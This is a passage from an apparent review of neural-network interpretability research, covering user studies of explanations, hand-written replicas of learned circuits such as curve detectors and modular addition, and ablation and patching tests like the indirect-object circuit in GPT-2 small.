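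Even the linear model's exact coefficients did not help people guess its answers (54.5% correct, against 53.1% without them). People edited much better while they could see the coefficients, but during testing, when they could not, the average drop in the model's confidence rose only from 5.9 to 8.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level in their text, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level and gives an interval of −0.2 to 6.0. Because that interval includes zero, a lasting benefit from the coefficients is best treated as unproven.

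People probably found editing easier than guessing because it takes less knowledge. To guess the linear model's answer, a person needs to know whether the weights of all the words in a review add up to more than a threshold. They can lower the model's confidence by deleting one word that they know counts towards "fake". Someone with a list of 40 influential words can do this without knowing the total.

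The most useful explanation of BERT was an approximation that disagreed with it on about one review in eight. LIME fitted its approximations to BERT's behavior around each practice review, but they gave no measurable help on new reviews. A list of words that matter across many reviews may be easier to apply to a new one.

The editing results give some evidence about BERT itself. If adding or deleting the listed words tends to lower BERT's confidence, those words influence its output. About one in five edits involved a listed word. But the results don't show how BERT gets from input to output. The substitute adds up separate weights for words, while BERT's layers repeatedly combine each word with its context, and participants could succeed without knowing about that difference.

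### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The experiments so far mostly involved laypeople and students. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the chess study mentioned earlier, involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. It tested whether people at that level could learn something new from the internals of AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

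AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took positions in which AlphaZero preferred one continuation to the alternatives and recorded the network's activations along each. They looked for a direction in activation space, with as few nonzero components as possible, on which the preferred continuation scored higher than the rejected ones at every step. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's plan might serve to increase. They also reversed the comparison to look for things a plan might serve to avoid. They used other positions that met the same condition as puzzles for that concept.

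Most candidates failed one of two tests. The first checked whether a machine could learn the concept. The researchers trained an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program on some of a concept's puzzles, then tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, the researchers then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates. At these rates, about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

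Each grandmaster first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles drawn from three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles and attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four grandmasters improved, by one to five puzzles each. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

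Of the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain may still be real, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

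The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because no comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers did make this comparison for the machine student, which learned less from random positions than from a concept's puzzles. The grandmasters, however, could have improved partly because they learned something general, such as to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players who routinely search for unusual ideas are less likely to be affected in this way. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and call the study a proof of concept.

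In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. Because of this weakness, White could later sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and two of four new ones afterwards.

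The grandmasters saw no activations, weights or names for the concepts. Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what unites the puzzles in this example. The study is therefore evidence that researchers can use a network's internals to select good teaching material, and some evidence that experts can learn from it. It does not establish that anyone can state what AlphaZero has learned. The grandmasters' scores also do not show that AlphaZero uses these directions when it chooses a move. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations along a direction and see whether the program played differently.

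### Experts who explore features

Much current interpretability research produces features and circuits instead of coefficients or highlighted words. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five PhD students a tool for browsing such features. All five did research related to interpretability and already knew about sparse autoencoders.

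The network classified news articles as world news, sport, business or science and technology. The autoencoder had 6,144 features, eight of which were active on any one token. Because there were too many features for a person to read, the tool ranked them by how strongly they were associated with a particular answer or mistake. For each feature, it displayed the passages that activated it most strongly and the network's answers on the articles that contained it. One feature responded to sports statistics, and the network nearly always classified articles containing it as sport.

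After a tutorial and some practice, each student explored the network for 30 minutes and then gave an interview. They liked the tool and found the rankings helpful. But the short passages often gave too little context to tell what a feature responded to, or whether an apparent mistake by the network was a wrong label in the data. Copying a passage into the tool's test box did not always produce the same activation, because words outside the passage had also affected the original activation. Several students doubted the quality of the features, and one thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs" (sparse autoencoders).

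These comments are useful to designers, and the failed copies show that a feature's label can be less reliable than the examples suggest. But Kerrigan and colleagues were testing the tool's usability, so they did not measure whether the students understood the network better afterwards. They also had no comparison group, and five people would have been too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

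*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends three more demanding tests. People could predict a model's behavior on new inputs, with and without an explanation, or propose fixes for its errors. They could also write descriptions of a feature, which researchers would compare with each other and with machine-written ones. Such studies are usually expensive, according to the review. Expertise can also distort the results, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a specialist in the model's subject, and vice versa.

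A prediction test for the news classifier could show some users the network's features and others only articles with the network's answers. The second group would be hard to outperform, because people can learn a lot from examples alone. In the experiments by Hase and Bansal, students without explanations predicted 63% of a network's answers on film reviews and 71% on the income data.

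## Case studies of small networks read weight by weight

The volunteers in those experiments worked briefly with explanations prepared by someone else. Some researchers have spent far longer on a single small network, reading its weights until they could state the algorithm it implements. One demanding way to check such a reading is to write the weights of a new network by hand to follow that algorithm, then compare it with the trained network.

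### Curve detectors written by hand

InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, has ten neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves at a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) explained in *Curve Circuits* how roughly 50,000 weights produce these neurons. The first layers detect small striped patches. Later layers combine the patches into lines, and the lines into curves.

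The weights follow a geometric rule. An arch, for example, rises on the left, runs level at the top and falls on the right. So a neuron that detects arches has positive weights from detectors of rising lines on the left, level lines in the middle and falling lines on the right. The other nine neurons use nearly the same weights, rotated. Earlier layers contain similar rotated copies, which reduces the amount to explain about fifty-fold, to the equivalent of 1,000 unrelated weights.

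Olah then built an artificial version, which Cammarata expanded. A short program filled in the weights of an empty network according to the rules, without copying the trained values. The handwritten neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles approximately as the trained ones did, but unlike the trained ones, they were not robust to changes in color and texture. Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* reports that the researchers also put the handwritten neurons into the original circuit and compared its performance, and calls the work a gold standard.

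This is strong evidence that the researchers read the weights correctly, because a wrong rule would probably have produced neurons that responded to something else. But the ten neurons are only part of how the network represents curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that the original neurons leave gaps between the angles they cover, and that a single multidimensional feature can cover every angle. On this account, the network represents angle as a continuous quantity, which the ten neurons measure only coarsely.

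### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 12 works like a 12-hour clock, where the count starts again after 12, so four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned from examples to add modulo 113. They found that the networks convert numbers into angles and add them by rotating around a circle.

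With a modulus of 7, a person can do the same calculation by hand. One step around the circle is w = 360°/7 ≈ 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is correct, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

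cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For a = 5 and b = 4, these give −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9°. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The table shows these scores, and also the totals after adding the scores from another circle on which each step is twice as long.

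| Answer c | Score on one circle | Total from two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

The extra circle widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra circles matter much more with a modulus of 113, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998 on any single circle. Different wrong answers come close on different circles, so adding the scores separates them all from the right one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda's networks used between three and eight step lengths, or frequencies.

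Nanda and colleagues found the waves in both the weights and the activations, and confirmed the algorithm by ablating individual frequencies. Their account also explained grokking, in which these networks first memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, then quite suddenly start to get new ones right. The weights showed that the underlying change was gradual, which test results alone would not have revealed. The circular algorithm was already forming while the network still failed on new examples, and performance jumped when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

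*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in recurrent networks and showed, by changing the weights, that high accuracy depends on these frequencies. But modular addition is an unusually favorable task because mathematicians already knew that it corresponds to rotation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to related mathematical operations, notes that this use of waves is specific to modular addition.

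### Another way to add

Not all networks trained on the same sums use this method. The 2023 study *The Clock and the Pizza* named the rotation method "Clock" and found that changing the training settings can produce another method, "Pizza".

A network that uses Pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 5 and 4, the midpoint lies in the direction 231.4°. Doubling that gives 462.9°, which again is the position of 2. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its distance from the center depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The resulting scores are

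|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

so the right answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 0 + 3, because 0 and 3 are almost on opposite sides of the circle. Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The two methods choose the same answers, so output agreement cannot distinguish them, but a researcher can do so by checking whether the scores depend on a − b.

An explanation of one network is therefore only a hypothesis about the next, even when both have learned the same task. How much the networks differ also depends on the level of description. Earlier researchers found that a simpler type of network uses about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that a more abstract algorithm covers all these cases. If so, the networks could share that algorithm, but anyone who wanted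 to edit one would still need to know which version it used.

### Language models with most of their weights removed

Language mostly lacks the tidy solutions that arithmetic has, but Gao and colleagues tried to get simple circuits anyway by building weight-sparse models. They trained the models on Python code, kept only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

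They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the model at its average activation. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

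The simplest circuit they describe closes quotation marks. In Python, a string of text can open with a single or double quotation mark but has to close with the same kind. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or similar units) and 9 edges (nonzero weights that connect them). An early layer has one neuron that is positive on both kinds of opening mark and another that is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.

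Several layers later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses both neurons. The neuron that detects any opening quotation mark determines which token the head copies from, and the neuron that distinguishes single from double marks determines what it copies. The model closes the string with a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative. These steps completely explain how the circuit does the task, in terms of individual weights.

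The four main parts of this circuit connect to the model through 41 edges, 9 of which are used in the task. The other 32 presumably matter for other text, and some of the parts do respond to things outside the task. The explanation therefore covers how the model closes quotation marks in these examples, but not what else the same neurons do.

A more complicated circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It detects each opening bracket, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted from this that the model should fail on long nested lists, because two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The full model did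 fail on such lists when they tested it. They also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Successful predictions like these are better evidence than a good fit to examples the researchers had already seen, because a wrong account would have been unlikely to predict such specific mistakes.

However, the diagram leaves out the 283 edges that connect this circuit's channels to the rest of the model, and another 1,217 edges of some parts that the researchers omitted. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The results show that these models contain clean circuits, but not how common such circuits are.

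Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models with the same capability. Better software could reduce this, but chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little efficiency from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

### Splitting ordinary weights into parts

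Another group of researchers leaves the model as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. The distance network shows the idea. Its four incoming weights form the matrix

[1, −1; −1, 1]

which is the column (1, −1) multiplied by the row (1, −1). Mathematicians call a matrix that is a single column times a single row rank-one. It reads one quantity, here x1 − x2, and writes it in one pattern, here with a plus sign to the first unit and a minus sign to the second. The four weights are easier to understand as this one part than as four separate numbers.

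A larger matrix is a sum of many such parts, and there are infinitely many ways to choose them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method for choosing simple parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any given input. Each part was as large as the whole network, which took too much memory for big models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by using rank-one parts. It also trained a second network to estimate which parts are needed for each input, whereas the earlier method kept a fixed number of the most influential parts (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

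Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the table that represents its vocabulary. If their method marks a part as unnecessary for an input, removing that part wholly or partly, in any combination with the other unnecessary parts, should not change the output. They trained the decomposition against an adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. The final decomposition used about 10,000 parts, with an average of 205 necessary for each token.

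The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows why the adversary matters. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of parts that would predict "her" with everything else switched off, and found six. Four of them carry the information that "princess" is female forward to the next word. The other two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts active, the probability of "her" rises to 90%.

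The six-part explanation is also badly incomplete. When the adversary could switch the supposedly unnecessary parts back on in any combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they do not counteract the parts of the model that make other words more likely. An explanation that could withstand the adversary needed 150 parts, and even then the probability fell to 44%. The researchers traced only the main pathways among the 150 and did not try to understand the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, since most researchers have tested a circuit only with everything else removed at once.

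The adversary may be too strict. It can combine tiny effects that would never matter together in normal use, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much an explanation needs to resist it. The decomposition as a whole also resists the adversary only to a limited degree, and a longer search changes the model's outputs drastically. Even without an adversary, the model running on only the parts marked as necessary predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training.

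Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their understanding by editing one part by hand. The part is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but not on colons elsewhere. They changed the pattern it writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, with the letter "o" as the mouth. The edit worked, although ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects. They say they picked a favorable example. Still, they read what a few thousand numbers in a language model do and got the change they intended by rewriting them directly.

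### Tiny networks that nobody has fully explained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks researchers have spent too little time trying to fully understand slightly complicated networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that read a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second-largest.

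| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handwritten version | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The handwritten version of the 10-weight network has the same two hidden units as the distance network. The first unit ends up holding how far the second number exceeds the first, and the second unit holds how far the first number exceeds the second. The network scores the first position by subtracting the second unit from the first, and it scores the second position by doing the reverse. If the list is 3, 5, the units hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

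The trained version has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are uneven. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the network compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. In four regions, the signs and relative sizes of the multiples guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the multiples have to be equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated that the network should make about one mistake in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

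By ARC's standard, an explanation should let someone calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, instead of measuring it on examples. For full understanding, the explanation must also leave no more unexplained coincidence, measured in bits, than training put into the network. Checking the signs and sizes of the 10 weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing the multiples in the four easy regions accounts for 4, and the two near-equalities account for 22. ARC considers the total of 40 bits a plausible estimate of how much selection the training had to do.

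Checking every region is infeasible for the 432-weight network because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC instead looked for meaningful units and found that two of the 16 hidden units together track the largest number so far. At each step, one is set to the sum of both units' previous values, and the other to the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or to zero if it does not. On the list 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2), and their sum is always the largest number so far. Three more units use these two to calculate the largest number with one item left out.

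ARC got no further than these five units, because most of the other 11 connect to many other units. The small errors in the approximate descriptions also add up. ARC extended the idea into a handwritten network that is more accurate than the trained one, but it has 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's units have no counterpart in it. So a handwritten network can work without showing that anyone understands the trained one. The evidence for the curve detectors was that the handwritten neurons closely resembled the originals, and ARC could not find that resemblance here.

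ARC's standard is much stricter than most researchers'. By a looser standard, such as being able to describe the main steps, the first five units are a good start. But ARC wants to estimate the probability of very rare behavior, and an explanation with unmeasured errors is not much use for that.

### What carries over to ordinary large models

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Researchers understand most of the curve circuit, which has 50,000 weights, but have not managed to explain a network with 432. The curve circuit repeats one pattern many times, while the small network seems to use nearly every unit for several purposes. Gao and colleagues made their sparse models both more capable and easier to interpret by enlarging them without adding nonzero weights. Large models may therefore have some advantages over tiny ones, although an ordinary large model also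 has far more connections to explain.

Some direct evidence suggests that lessons from specially trained models apply to ordinary ones. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in ordinary models of similar capability, which suggests that the ordinary models count brackets in a related way. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and both models had only four layers.

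Explaining single weights has been less successful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. To pass, a rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the harm done by removing the weight and apply to no more than half of the text. In two sparse models trained for readability, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

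The choice of tasks is another reason for caution, because adding numbers, detecting curves and matching brackets all have short solutions that a person could write down in advance. None of these case studies tests Lillicrap and Kording's argument, which concerned things that people cannot summarise, such as everything a person knows about balloons. The princess example comes closest to ordinary language, and it took at least 150 parts to account for one word in a model about 15,000 times smaller than one with a trillion weights.

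These studies show that some trained weights can be read. They are much weaker evidence that a large model can be read as a whole, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They suggest a more modest goal, which is to couple a sparse model to a large one only on a narrow range of important text, such as text involving deception. Researchers would not have to explain everything the large model does, but they would have to choose the right text in advance and would learn nothing about how the model behaves on other text.

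## Experiments that change a model's internals to test an explanation

Writing a network by hand shows that an explanation could work. Researchers can test whether the explanation describes a particular trained network by changing that network while it runs. If the explanation is right, changing the parts it includes should change the output as predicted, and changing other parts should make no difference.

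Suppose someone claims that the distance network uses its first hidden unit when x1 is larger and its second when x2 is larger. For x1 = 3 and x2 = 5, the output is 2. The claim implies that setting the second unit to zero will change the output to 0 and that setting the first to zero will leave it at 2, and both predictions are correct.

### From removing a part to swapping a value

Setting an activation to zero is the most obvious form of ablation, but it can disrupt a network even when the activation carries no information about the input. Suppose a unit always outputs about 10, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it. Setting the unit to zero would disrupt later calculations. Researchers therefore often use mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of inputs. This removes the information that varies between those inputs while keeping what they have in common.

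Patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves the activation of one part of the model from that run, then substitutes it when running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

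Patching can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests claims about what each part does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example of a part that is claimed to detect only whether the input is even. If the claim is true, researchers should be able to replace the part's activation on one even number with its activation on any other even number without changing the output. The full method makes such swaps separately along every path from input to output, inside and outside the circuit. This is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

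An interchange intervention compares a network with an algorithm proposed to explain it. Researchers match each intermediate value in the algorithm to part of the network. They then swap in the corresponding values from a different input, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

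For example, a researcher can test whether the distance network follows the algorithm "take two one-sided differences and add them." On 3 and 5, the differences are 0 and 2. On 9 and 4, they are 5 and 0. Running the algorithm on 3 and 5, but with the first difference from 9 and 4, gives 5 + 2 = 7. Making the same swap in the network's first hidden unit also gives 7.

The rival explanation from the first section was "find the larger number, find the smaller number, subtract". If it were right, replacing the larger number with the one from the second pair would give 9 − 3 = 6. But in the network, swapping the first unit gives 7, swapping the second gives 0, and swapping both gives 5. No swap of whole units gives 6, so the test counts against this explanation, even though the explanation gives the right output on every ordinary input.

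### A circuit for choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used ablation and patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used this task, partly because the answer is a single token and researchers can easily vary the names and sentence patterns.

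A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference that large makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

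They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that is left. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Others, called S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, which is usually "Mary".

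To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They replaced what one head sends directly to a later part with what it would send if the sentence contained three unrelated names. They held the other heads between those two points fixed and measured how far the logit difference fell. Once they had found the name movers, they repeated the process to find which heads influence them, and so on.

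Another experiment tested what information the S-inhibition heads send, which could be the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. Patching in activations with the position reversed changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. Reversing only the name reduced the difference to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. Both therefore have an effect, but position matters more.

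The earlier heads that detect the repetition seem to send only the position of the repeated name. Patching them with activations from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Using activations from sentences with the positions reversed had at least 88% of that effect. This test resembles causal scrubbing because the explanation determines which swaps should be harmless.

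Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when it fails.

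### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for a circuit C. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average when they mean-ablate every attention head outside C. They took the means from sentences with three different names, which have the same grammar but lack the information needed to choose a name.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model, so that

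|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads, this gap is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. In the terms introduced earlier, this measures something closer to output agreement than to internal faithfulness, because it compares only the final scores.

A circuit can be faithful and still lack backup parts like those described earlier. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the right name. They added eight of these backups to the circuit.

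A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model when researchers remove the same heads from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a search that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap found a difference of 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the test.

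A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which removing v as well makes a substantial difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed, because removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original. This is a low threshold, and some of the heads contribute little.

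A simpler circuit with half as many heads and no backup heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, better than the larger circuit's 0.46. But it did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

These figures cover only the attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, running normally. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads move the names around but leaves some necessary steps unexplained.

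### How the test affects the score

Later researchers often use a score that allows for how well the model would do with everything ablated:

score = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Suppose the full model chooses the right name 98% of the time, the circuit 74%, and a completely ablated model 50%, which is no better than guessing. The score is (74 − 50)/(98 − 50) = 0.5. Dividing 74 by 98 without subtracting the baseline would give 0.76, which makes the circuit look much better than it is.

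The score is 0 if the circuit does no better than the baseline and 1 if it matches the full model, but it can fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in one small model and 0.07 for a circuit in another. A score well above 1, such as 3.48, also indicates a poor match to the full model, usually because the circuit lacks parts that push against the answer.

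Miller and colleagues found that even small changes to the test can alter the score of a fixed circuit. They started from the procedure that had given Wang's circuit 87% and varied it:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole parts | Much higher; the median is well over 100% |
| Patch in activations from other sentences instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly for connections |
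| Ablate heads at every word, including words where the circuit uses them | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

The result for connections is especially awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so ablating connections tests their claim most closely. Miller and colleagues suggest that if Wang and colleagues had seen scores above 100%, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different connections.

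Another invented example illustrates the last row. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%, even though it matches the model on neither sentence. Scoring the sentences separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in the real circuit, where scores on a few sentences reached tens of thousands of percent. A score can become this large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

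Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies that used ablation or patching, and no two had used the same procedure. Some of the variation is legitimate because different ablations test different things. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit has to include the parts of the model that work this out. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. In tests on tiny models with known answers, which a later section covers, they found that the correct circuit depended on the type of ablation.

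A score such as "87% faithful" means little without a description of the test. Miller and colleagues recommend stating the procedure precisely and reporting the worst cases as well as the average. These precautions are sensible, but they don't address the possibility that the intervention itself may make the network work in an unusual way.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers often patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole part of the network, because networks seem to store many features as directions. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change the output as an explanation predicts even if the network does not normally use that direction.

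The paper's simplest example has one input x and three hidden units with activations h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. The output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through the third unit, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in the activations from an input of 5, but only along the direction that raises h1 and h2 equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, so the patch adds the average, 2, to each. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network responds as if its input were 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, the only one that normally carries the signal to the output. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

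Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the heads that send the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use it, but Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little. Makelov and colleagues trained a program to find the direction in the MLP that most affected the choice of name, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, which the position signal has to pass through. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference, where 100% means that the right name's logit was, on average, no higher than the wrong name's.

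| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The best single direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction cannot affect the MLP's output. If the direction works as claimed, removing that part should make little difference, but it eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in both tests. For that direction, the removed part was the one that the name movers cannot read. The researchers could still find an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

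Dormant pathways may explain why the fact edits described in the first section worked in layers that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that a common type of edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it too can work by activating a dormant pathway.

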